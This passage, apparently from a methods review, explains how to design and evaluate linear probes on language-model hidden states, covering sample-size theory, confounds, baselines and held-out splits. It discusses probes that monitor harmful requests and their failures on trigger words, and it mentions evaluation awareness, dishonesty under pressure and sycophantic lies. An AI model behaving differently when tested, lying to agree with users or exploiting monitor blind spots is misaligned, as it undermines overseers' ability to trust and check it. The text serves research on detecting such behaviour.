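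The mean difference did worse than the tuned probe, by 7.2 points across layers and 4.0 at the best layer. This fits the theory for correlated coordinates, but the logistic probes used standardised hidden states and the mean difference used raw ones, which may explain part of the gap. These training sets also had hundreds or thousands of examples, which makes the scatter easier to estimate than with 48.

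### Accurate probes can point in different directions

The penalty also affects how much the weight vector changes from one training set to another. In the isotropic model, two probes fitted on separate sets of prompts have a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) of about

s² / (s² + d/n)

With n = 48, d = 4,096 and s = 5, two probes fitted independently for the same property have a cosine similarity of 0.23, which puts their directions about 77 degrees apart. Each probe is still 99% accurate. High held-out accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the model's direction for a property.

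*RAPTOR* measured this stability by refitting each probe 20 times, leaving out a random 20% of the examples each time. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the average cosine similarity between refits had a median of 0.90 for the tuned probes and 0.81 for those with the fixed penalty. The mean difference was even more stable on average. These figures are higher than non-overlapping samples would give, because any two refits shared about 80% of their examples.

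### When an exact fit does little harm

Some labels in a training set may be wrong or arbitrary, and a probe that fits every label fits those too. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this does not harm prediction. They studied the exact fit with the smallest weights, which is what ridge regression approaches as λ goes to zero. Their answer depends on the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix (these are not the penalty λ) and on two effective ranks of what remains after removing the k strongest directions:

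r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

The second, R_k, is the participation ratio of the remaining directions. The theorem splits the directions at k*, the first k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The harm from noisy labels is then k*/n + n/R_{k*}, up to constant factors. This is small only when there are few strong directions compared with n and many weak ones with fairly similar variances. The total variance divided by the largest variance, r₀, must also be small compared with n, or the fit may miss much of the real signal.

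For example, suppose the hidden states of 48 prompts have a variance of 1 in five directions and 0.001 in the other 4,091. The weak directions add about 4.1 to each prompt's squared length, but only about ±0.06 to the inner product of two different prompts. The Gram matrix is therefore close to that of the five strong directions plus 4.1 times the identity matrix. An exact fit then acts like a ridge fit with λ = 4.1 on the strong directions, and uses the weak directions to fit the remaining errors. On a new prompt, the weak directions' contributions mostly cancel out, adding noise with a standard deviation of at most about 0.11 to a score whose targets are +1 and −1. In the theorem's terms, k*/n is 0.10 and n/R_{k*} is 0.01.

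The theorem guarantees only that the fit predicts nearly as well as the best linear rule. If the labels are random, even the best rule does no better than guessing. The guarantee also applies to squared error rather than classification accuracy, and it assumes that the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. Because the theorem doesn't specify its constants, it can't guarantee that a particular 48-prompt probe will predict well.

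*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification* (Tsigler, 2025) extends the analysis to two groups with opposite averages, where some training labels may be flipped at random. If the groups are very far apart, the conditions for benign overfitting are the same as in regression. The exact fit comes close to the best direction without label noise, but label noise can change the direction of the weight vector considerably.

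### How many examples probes need in practice

*RAPTOR* has its own theory of how accuracy depends on the number of examples. The theory assumes isotropic Gaussian inputs whose labels depend, with some randomness, on one true direction, and it predicts accuracy from the signal strength λ and the ratio n/d. The researchers tested it on real hidden states by training on six different fractions of the data in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. With the best λ for each combination, the median correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.90. This is weaker support than it looks, because d was constant within each combination. Only n varied, and any formula in which accuracy rises with n would correlate well with the measurements.

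Monitors often have thousands of ordinary examples to train on but only a handful of harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this kind of imbalance on spam emails and on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models into answering dishonestly. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples with either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). The extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was 0.007 or less.

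The mean-difference model suggests why the gain is limited. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the estimate of δ has noise variance (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)/4 per coordinate. Ten positives and 1,750 negatives give about the same variance as 20 of each. Adding negatives to a balanced set can therefore at most double its effective size, although in practice the extra negatives may also help the classifier estimate the scatter.

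Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam examples. Doubling the positives with these helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but increasing them ten or twenty times made the probes worse. Spam is an easy concept, the researchers excluded examples that the model did not answer correctly, and the reported gains are averages over the five probe types with the highest AUROC. The results are encouraging for rare behaviours that a model represents clearly, but they do not show that ten examples are enough for subtler ones.

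*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) found that the number of examples a probe needs depends heavily on how varied the concept is. The study trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. It tested them on 14 collections of conversations and repeated the main experiments on four models. For each learning curve, it estimated the half-gain size, which is the number of examples at which a probe reaches half of its eventual improvement. The median half-gain size was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

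Each concept covered several kinds of conversation. Instruction following, for example, included unjustified refusals and answers that contradicted a supplied document. When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on a single kind, the median half-gain size was only 7 to 11 for all three concepts. When the training set mixed the kinds, it was still about as useful for high-stakes situations as a set containing only the kind being tested, but probes for instruction following needed about five times as many examples. The concepts ranked in the same order on real conversations, where the ratio of mixed to single-kind examples needed was 1.5 for high-stakes situations, 2.5 for harmful replies and 4.7 for instruction following.

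The accuracy formula assumes a single δ, so it doesn't account for this effect. Suppose a concept has six equally common kinds, each with s = 5, whose class differences are perpendicular to one another. Averaging over the kinds leaves only a sixth of each difference in the weight vector. With 48 prompts and d = 4,096, accuracy drops from 99% for one kind to 67% for six. A few dozen prompts can therefore be enough for a narrow concept but far too few for a broad one, even if every kind is easy to recognise.

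### Does a larger hidden state help?

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) trained probes to distinguish prompts about positive and negative emotions, using models of different families and sizes. On held-out emotions, the probes were clearly more accurate for models with more than 2,000 coordinates per hidden state than for those with fewer. The researchers conclude that abstract concepts need a sufficiently large space to be represented linearly.

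The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of coordinates from the effect of model quality. Larger models usually have longer hidden states, but they also have more layers and parameters and have often been trained on more text. In the same paper's plots of hidden states, the two groups of prompts overlapped in Qwen0.5B and GPT-XL and were distinct in Qwen7B and Llama2-7B. Qwen7B has about fourteen times as many parameters as Qwen0.5B. Tyagi and Heimersheim's finding that larger Qwen3 models tend to need fewer positive examples has the same problem.

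Among stronger models, probes were not consistently more accurate when hidden states had more coordinates. Buckmann and Hill got 80% average accuracy from 100 training sentences with Llama2 7B, and 79% with Llama2 13B, whose hidden states have 5,120 coordinates instead of 4,096. In *RAPTOR*, tuned probes averaged 87.7% at the best layer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 86.9% on Qwen-32B-Instruct, which also has 5,120 coordinates and about four times as many parameters as the Llama model.

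Under the formula, adding coordinates can raise accuracy only if they also separate the two groups. Coordinates that contain only noise lower it. A fairer test would be to train several models on the same text, with similar parameter counts but different values of d, and then fit probes on the same prompts in each.

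## Building prompt sets that differ only in the property of interest

Suppose a researcher takes 500 harmful requests from a safety benchmark and 500 harmless ones from a chat log. Nearly all the benchmark requests end in a full stop, but few of the chat messages do. A probe that responds only to the final punctuation mark will score well, even on held-out prompts from the same two collections. Punctuation is a confound, a feature that differs between the two groups along with the property of interest. Length, layout, vocabulary and dataset of origin are other common confounds.

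The remedy is to choose the prompts differently. Adding more prompts from the same collections does not help, because they repeat the same difference. A test with shuffled labels does not help either, because shuffling breaks the label's link to punctuation as well as its link to harm.

### When the label and the dataset coincide

Sahoo and colleagues designed their study of Qwen3-14B to expose this problem. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deductive reasoning, ARC-Challenge for inductive reasoning, and αNLI for abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for some observations). Their probe reached 100% cross-validated accuracy at layer 32. This does not show that the model represents the three types of reasoning separately, because each type came from a single benchmark and the probe could equally have learned to recognise the benchmarks.

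To find out how much of the accuracy came from format, Sahoo and colleagues used residualisation. This means predicting each coordinate of the hidden state from the suspected confounds by linear regression, subtracting the prediction and fitting the probe to the remainder. Neuroscientists use the same method. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, for example, regressed eight confounding variables out of magnetic recordings of the brain before decoding them. Sahoo and colleagues removed three features: the benchmark each task came from, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

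That conclusion does not follow, because accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. Regressing out the benchmark makes the average residual zero for each benchmark, and therefore for each type of reasoning. Groups with the same average cannot be linearly separable, because if a flat boundary separated them, their averages would lie on opposite sides of it. The best weights for a logistic probe are then all zero. The researchers used ridge regression, which leaves some of the original differences, but at most 0.4% with λ = 1 and 250 tasks per benchmark.

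The toy example of food and technology prompts shows the same effect. Suppose the food questions all came from a cookery site and the technology questions from a computing forum. Regressing out the site leaves first coordinates of −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3 for food, and 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3 for technology. Both groups now average zero on the coordinate the topic probe used, even though their topics differ.

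Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may also remove genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only option count and response length, but leave this for future work. That test would be fairer but still imperfect, because option count also identifies the αNLI class, whose tasks have two options while all the others have four. A classifier given only option count can label all 250 αNLI tasks and half of the other 500 correctly, for an accuracy of 66.7%. The paper reports 33.3%, so something probably went wrong in that test.

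A more informative check used only the 500 four-option tasks. The probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so option count cannot be the whole explanation. The benchmarks also differ in subject, vocabulary and the passage that precedes each LogiQA question, as well as in the type of reasoning they are meant to require. This design therefore cannot distinguish source from reasoning type, though the model may still have separate representations of reasoning types.

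Residualisation is more useful when the confound and the label overlap only partly, but it can still remove some of the signal the probe needs. Suppose the two groups are the same size, two formats are equally common, and the hidden states encode the property but not the format. If format matches the label in 75% of prompts, regressing out format removes 25% of the difference between the group averages. At 95% it removes 81%, and at 100% it removes everything. Linear regression can also leave nonlinear effects of the confound in place. It is therefore better to break the link between confound and label when choosing the prompts.

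### Matched pairs

The most direct method is to write prompts in pairs that differ only in the property of interest. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) pairs true sentences with false ones, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", keeping the subject and template the same and changing one content word. Topic and sentence structure contribute about equally to the averages for the true and false sentences, so they largely cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The changed word also varies from pair to pair, so no single word indicates the label.

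Even a small edit can change more than one property of a prompt. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that models distinguish tests from ordinary use. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with a line like "You are talking to a real user:" in one prompt and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" in the other. These lines differ in whether the model is being evaluated and in whether it is talking to a person or a machine.

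The researchers then tested the probe on separate data, with real conversations as one class and questions from an honesty benchmark as the other. AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 for all six models. This is better evidence than a score on more pairs of the same kind, because the probe was not trained on either format. But the two test sets differed from each other in many ways, so the score does not show which difference the probe responded to.

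Noël (2026) measured how much the wording of such pairs matters in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. He wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 contrasts around identical task text. For each contrast, the probe's direction was the difference between the two group averages. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

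A single task recovered the direction for a given wording almost exactly, with a cosine of 0.99. Forty-eight prompts that all use one wording therefore provide little more information about the concept than two do. In another researcher's set of pairs with varied wording, the direction from a single item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the full direction, but the directions from two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.93 with each other.

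The choice of wording can reverse a study's conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël calculated the correlation between model size and how well the direction separated test prompts from real user requests. Changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Noël also estimated how reliably a probe score ranks these models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.018 with one wording. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. These figures depend on the 36 contrasts and the four models, and the models may not differ much. Still, a researcher with time to write 24 pairs will usually learn more from six wordings with four tasks each than from one wording with 24 tasks.

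### Crossed designs

Some confounds are hard to hold constant. Benchmark questions, for instance, tend to have lettered options and a fixed layout. A crossed design instead includes every combination of property and confound. With two contexts (evaluation and ordinary use) and two formats (benchmark and casual), 48 prompts give 12 for each of the four combinations. Half the prompts in each context then have the benchmark format, so format alone predicts the context no better than chance.

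Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared this design with the usual one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from casual messages that people had sent to a chatbot. The benchmark questions were longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova selected messages with a similar distribution of lengths, leaving 1,076 prompts in each group. The crossed probe was trained on all four cells. To fill the cell for ordinary use in benchmark format, a language model rewrote chatbot messages as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

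| Prompts | Intended context | Format | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines from a dialogue benchmark | evaluation | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chatbot messages | ordinary use | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chatbot messages rewritten as questions | ordinary use | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by format in both of the cells that were not in its training data. It classified almost none of the chatbot messages as evaluation when the model rewrote them in an academic tone but kept them free-form, so formal language did not have the same effect as format. Some of the rewritten questions also included an answer, which introduced a new confound. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites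 as evaluation, which understated its dependence on format.

The crossed probe's scores are harder to interpret. All the ordinary-use prompts came from the same collection of chatbot messages, in original or rewritten form, so a prompt's source still predicted whether it was ordinary use or evaluation. The casual evaluation prompts were single lines of dialogue, shorter than the other prompts, and may not have contained any sign of a test. The crossed probe classified none of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as evaluation, although both are safety benchmarks. It no longer relied on benchmark format, but it had probably not learned a general concept of evaluation.

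### Several sources for each class

If each class comes from a single dataset, a probe can separate the classes by the writing habits of each dataset's writers instead of the property of interest. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes for harmful requests, each trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes used the last token's hidden state at the final layer of models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but ranged from 0% to 43% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests absent from the training data.

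The researchers then asked GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these edited prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the edited prompts to change the style of instruction, accuracy rose to 83–100%. Individual words also affected the results. The probes gave false alarms on 40–80% of safe requests that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

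The edited prompts and the false alarms are good evidence that these probes relied on phrasing and trigger words. The rephrasing test is weaker evidence because it included only harmless prompts. The probes had labelled most of the unfamiliar harmful requests harmless, so they may have labelled the rephrased prompts harmless only because the wording was unfamiliar. Rephrasing the original harmful requests as well would have settled this. The study also does not show that the models fail to represent harm. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time.

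Drawing each class from several datasets makes the features of any one dataset less useful to the probe, but it does not remove features that all the datasets in a class share. If every harmful collection consists of short "how to" questions and every harmless one of long messages, adding more collections of each kind changes little. The harmless class needs some "how to" questions and some alarming words, and the harmful class needs requests without them. A source that supplies both classes is particularly useful. XSTest, the collection that contains the Python question, also includes unsafe requests, and Tsatsos used all 450 of its prompts to train probes for unsafe requests. Testing on a category or source left out of training can show whether the probe still depends on something specific to those it was trained on.

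### Text-only baselines

Researchers rarely think of every confound in advance. A text-only baseline, a classifier trained and tested on the same prompts as the probe but using only their text, helps reveal the ones they missed. If it does as well as the probe, the prompts give no evidence that the hidden states add any information beyond the wording.

Tsatsos used four such classifiers. One counted single words, another also counted pairs of adjacent words, a third counted sequences of three to five characters, and the last used only the length of the prompt. The first three used TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words or sequences that appear in few prompts. Tsatsos fitted them with logistic regression on the same folds as the probes and used the strongest, the one based on character sequences, as the baseline.

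*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of probe results. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and sorted its replies into correct answers, refusals and confabulations (confident wrong answers). Kazei then used probes to predict the outcome from the hidden state just before the model began its reply. The baselines used TF-IDF, simple features such as length and whether the question mentioned a year, and the question's subject and expected difficulty.

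| What the probe predicted | Most common label | Best text baseline | Probe | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, events before the training cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or confabulation | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
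| Refusal or confabulation, events after the cutoff | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

For correctness, the probe's 82.4% is only 2.4 points above the text baseline, which is less than the variation between folds. Those 2.4 points also include a small selection effect, because Kazei reported the best of 29 layers. The probe's gain over always guessing the most common label, which gives 70.0%, is 12.4 points, but the text baseline achieves 10 of those. For refusal, the gains are about four times the variation between folds. Kazei's explanation is that refusal is the model's own next action, so the hidden state must carry information about it, whereas correctness depends partly on facts outside the model.

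The weak result for correctness does not apply to all models. On balanced samples from PopQA, another set of factual questions, the gain was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Other studies also find that the probes' gain over text baselines depends on what they predict and when. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text baselines. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for steps in a model's reasoning beat the text baseline overall but were slightly worse at detecting when the model was breaking a problem into parts, because models tend to use stock phrases for this. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a modest gain over text when probes read the hidden states before the model reasons,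 and a much larger gain afterwards.

Small prompt sets make word-count baselines look worse than they should. If the 40 training prompts mention bombs but not grenades, a TF-IDF classifier learns nothing about the word "grenade". A probe may still classify a prompt about grenades correctly, because the language model learned in training that the two words are related. The probe then beats the baseline by recognising related words, which doesn't show that it recognises harm. A stricter baseline uses sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to summarise a text's meaning. *Structured but Silent* included this baseline, which did no better than word counts on the misleading requests.

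A probe that only matches the accuracy of a word-counting baseline does not necessarily rely on superficial features. Words are part of what makes a request harmful, so a probe that detects harm and a baseline that counts words can both reach 100% on the same prompts. To tell them apart, a researcher needs prompts on which they would give different answers, such as safe requests with alarming words.

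### Excess separability

Braun turned the comparison with text into a measurement called excess separability, which is the probe's accuracy at a given layer minus that of a classifier trained on a declared list of nuisance features. The list includes average token embeddings, character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and how well a different language model predicts the text.

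Braun developed the measure to test whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. For this purpose, a prompt's wording should not reveal which of the two sets it belongs to. The nuisance classifier can check this before anyone fits a probe. On WikiMIA, a collection that separates older texts from newer ones, it reached 86% without using the model under test, so probe accuracy on WikiMIA is weak evidence of what the model has seen. On texts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large text corpus, the classifier scored between 49% and 52%.

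Subtracting the nuisance accuracy can produce false positives when the nuisance classifier has many features. Braun simulated hidden states with 96 coordinates for a model that had seen none of the questions. A test based on the largest excess across layers wrongly found contamination in 3% of runs with 96 nuisance features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. As the formula with d/n predicts, the nuisance classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% as features were added, so the excess grew although the hidden states had not changed. The same bias could easily arise with a few dozen prompts and thousands of character sequences as features.

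Braun tested how accuracy changes across layers, because the nuisance accuracy is the same for every layer and so cancels out. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to read at deeper layers, which requires a further correction. Braun estimated this correction from two subsets of prompts that the model had not seen. In tests on models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, the estimate varied more than the result it was meant to correct. One p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for the correction's uncertainty.

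Excess separability can also miss confounds, because it accounts only for the features on the list. If one group's sentences put the main clause first and the other's put it last, word counts and average embeddings will barely differ between the groups, and the probe's advantage will look like knowledge inside the model. The comparison across layers cannot detect a property that is equally easy to read at every layer.

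Subtracting the nuisance accuracy can also remove too much when the property depends on what a prompt says. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful because of the word "bomb", yet any accuracy the nuisance classifier gains from that word is subtracted from the probe's accuracy.

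## Choosing which prompts to hold out

If a researcher holds out prompts at random, most will share a topic and sentence pattern with some of the training prompts. Holding out a whole category or dataset is a harder test, and success supports a broader claim.

| What the researcher holds out | What is new to the probe | What high accuracy supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Only the individual prompts | The probe works on more prompts from the same collection |
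| Whole templates or paraphrase groups | The wording or the question | The probe does more than recognise sentences it has seen |
| Whole categories | The topic | The same boundary works on unfamiliar topics |
| Whole datasets | Topic, wording, format and writers | The probe works outside the collections it was trained on |

### Paraphrases and matched pairs

Suppose a researcher writes 24 questions in two wordings each, such as "How do I boil an egg?" and "What is the way to boil an egg?" The researcher tosses a coin for each question and labels both wordings with the result. The labels are random, so no probe can be expected to do better than 50% on new questions.

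If the researcher divides these 48 prompts into six folds at random, each test prompt has 40 of the other 47 prompts in its training set, so the chance that its paraphrase is among them is 40/47, or 85%. Suppose the two wordings of a question have similar hidden states, different questions have orthogonal ones, and the ridge probe has no intercept. When the paraphrase is in the training set, it alone determines the test prompt's score, so the probe assigns the paraphrase's label, which is always correct. In the other 15% of cases, the probe's expected accuracy is 50%. Its overall expected accuracy is therefore 93%, even though the labels were assigned by coin flip. Leave-one-out cross-validation would give 100%. If both wordings always go into the same fold, expected accuracy is 50%, which is correct for random labels.

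Splitting a matched pair between the training and test sets lowers accuracy instead, because its two prompts have opposite labels. Suppose the two prompts share a topic and the hidden states contain no information about the property. The probe then gives the held-out prompt its partner's label, which is wrong. Accuracy falls to about 7% with six random folds and to 0% with leave-one-out. If the hidden states do contain information about the property, splitting the pairs can hide it.

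Paraphrases and matched pairs should stay together on the same side of the split. If each prompt in a pair has three paraphrases, all eight prompts belong to one group. GroupKFold in scikit-learn makes such splits from a list of group numbers.

Grouping matters less when a collection has few repeats. Only five of Noël's 400 prompts repeated another prompt's text. A classifier that counted words separated the test questions from real user requests with an AUROC of 0.994, and keeping the repeats together lowered this only to 0.993. The wording revealed the class of nearly every prompt, and grouping repeats cannot fix that.

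### Leaving out one category at a time

To find out whether a probe for politically sensitive prompts works on unfamiliar topics, a researcher can train it on every topic except Tibet and then test it on Tibet. A leave-one-category-out test does this for each topic in turn:

1. Assign every prompt to a category, together with its matched control and any paraphrases. Each category needs prompts with both labels.
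2. Set one category aside.
3. Choose the layer and λ using only the other categories, then fit the probe on them.
4. Score the omitted category without changing the weights or the threshold.
5. Repeat this for every category, and report each category's accuracy as well as the average.

The separate figures matter because an average can hide a complete failure in one category. With six equally large categories, a probe that averages 92% could be about equally accurate on all of them, or it could be perfect on five and perform at chance on the sixth.

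High accuracy in every category rules out explanations that depend on one topic, such as the word "Tibet". It shows that the two groups of prompts differ in a similar way across topics, but not what the difference is. If the sensitive prompts end in a full stop in every category and the controls do not, a probe that responds only to punctuation will pass all the tests. The same can happen if one person wrote all the sensitive prompts and a language model wrote all the controls. Leaving out categories exposes only confounds that vary between categories. To detect the others, the researcher needs test prompts in which punctuation or authorship no longer matches the label.

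### Prompts as a sample from a population

A researcher who reports a probe's accuracy usually wants the result to apply to prompts that nobody has written yet. The prompts in the study are a sample, and so are its templates and categories. Forty-eight prompts that share a template cover 48 questions but only one template, so they give no information about how accuracy varies between templates. Noël traces the warning against overlooking this to the psychologist Herbert Clark, who in 1973 criticised researchers for treating the particular words in their experiments as if they were the whole language.

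Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory from the 1970s, turns this into a calculation. Noël applied it to probe scores that researchers use to compare models. If each model's score is an average over k wordings and n tasks, the reliability of the comparison is

σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mt/n + σ²_r/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance of the real differences between models. The next two terms measure how much the differences between models change with the wording and with the task, and σ²_r is the variance left over. Adding tasks reduces only the last two terms in the denominator.

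In Noël's data, the wording term was 13.4 times the task term. Suppose that σ²_m is 1, the wording term is 4, the task term is 0.3 and the remainder is zero. Twenty-four tasks in one wording then give a reliability of 0.20, while four tasks, each in six wordings, give 0.57 with the same number of prompts. Noël estimates that reaching 0.80, a conventional standard, would take about nine wordings if models differ as much as published scores suggest. For the OLMo-2 models, the estimate from measured variances was ten.

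These figures describe the ranking of models, but a similar argument applies to a probe's held-out accuracy. If accuracy varies a lot between categories, adding prompts to the existing categories soon stops helping, and the error bars should reflect the number of categories. The calculation also assumes that the wordings are a random sample, but researchers nearly always write or choose them deliberately, so it is uncertain what population they represent.

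### Separability and transfer in the brain

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode information from the activity of many neurons. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measured separability and transfer independently. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had learned to respond to four images. The correct responses and rewards depended on which of two contexts was in force, and this changed without warning. The four images and two contexts made eight types of trial.

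There are 35 ways to divide eight trial types into two groups of four. One of them corresponds to context, another to whether the monkey gets a reward, and most to nothing in particular. For each division, the researchers trained a linear decoder on some trials of all eight types and tested it on other trials of the same types. The average accuracy over the 35 divisions is the shattering dimensionality. It is high if a linear decoder can reproduce almost any labelling of the trial types.

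The second measure, cross-condition generalisation performance, closely resembles the leave-one-category-out test. The researchers trained a decoder on some of the trial types and tested it on the rest. For instance, a decoder could be trained to distinguish the contexts on rewarded trials and then tested on unrewarded ones. They averaged the result over the possible choices of training types. Because a few new trial types can fall on the correct side of a boundary by luck, they simulated trial types with random positions as a baseline.

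Just after an image appeared, the shattering dimensionality was 0.88 or 0.89 in all three brain areas. Decoders could recover nearly every division of the trial types, including the meaningless ones. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, decoders identified the context with about 90% accuracy on familiar trial types but were at chance on new ones. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the image appeared, they were again about 90% accurate on familiar types and about 80% accurate on new ones. An ordinary held-out test, which uses new trials of familiar types, could not have distinguished these two cases.

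Transfer accuracy also tracked behaviour more closely than ordinary decoding accuracy did. Before the image appeared, transfer accuracy was 7 to 11 percentage points lower on trials where the monkeys went on to make a mistake, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not change by a statistically significant amount. A later study, *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, found that neurons' preferences for one context over another were unrelated across two sets of stimuli early in learning (r = −0.15). By the end of learning, these preferences were correlated (r = 0.37), and decoders trained on one set worked on the other.

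Hidden states can be highly separable and still allow transfer. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small artificial network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A linear decoder on the network's last hidden layer could reproduce all 35 divisions of the digits almost perfectly, but only the two divisions that the network had learned to report transferred to new digits better than the random baseline.

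### Truth probes across tasks

Early tests of transfer in language models were encouraging. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Including both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in the training set helped. True and false statements of these two kinds separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion model.

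The Spanish test has a weakness, because true statements about translations are also more probable as text. The correlation between truth and the model's log probability was 0.95, so a probe for plausible text could be mistaken for a truth probe. Marks and Tegmark checked this by training probes on non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings. These probes did well on the translations but worse than chance on datasets where false statements were more probable, such as those containing "not". The probes trained on truth did better on average, so plausibility cannot explain all of their success.

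Later studies used more varied tasks and found more failures. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. The probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between facts, biology and mathematics. On every dataset, probes trained on the other six had substantially lower AUROC than probes trained on that dataset.

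The researchers attribute this to nearly orthogonal directions, which they define as having a cosine similarity below 0.5. That includes angles as small as 60 degrees. Cosine similarity predicted transfer only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59. It is a weak guide when training sets are small, because two accurate probes for the same property can have very different weight vectors.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took up to 50 questions from each of several benchmarks and, for each benchmark, subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. Across five models, the resulting directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.31, and most were below 0.17. They conclude that models represent different kinds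 of correctness separately.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between the science and biology directions was below 0.16. Yet choosing answers with the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 percentage points over choosing the model's most probable answer. The direction fitted on biology gave no improvement, which the researchers attribute to the small, noisy set of biology questions. If they are right, the low similarity is due more to a poor estimate of the biology direction than to how the model represents biology.

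Their evidence for a separate TruthfulQA direction is stronger. In the three smallest models, the science direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while a direction fitted on TruthfulQA improved it by 38 to 45. But the fitting and test questions both came from TruthfulQA, so some of the larger gain may come from how its writers phrased false answers.

### One boundary for several kinds of truth

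Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that two datasets can share a direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. But these probes were close to chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

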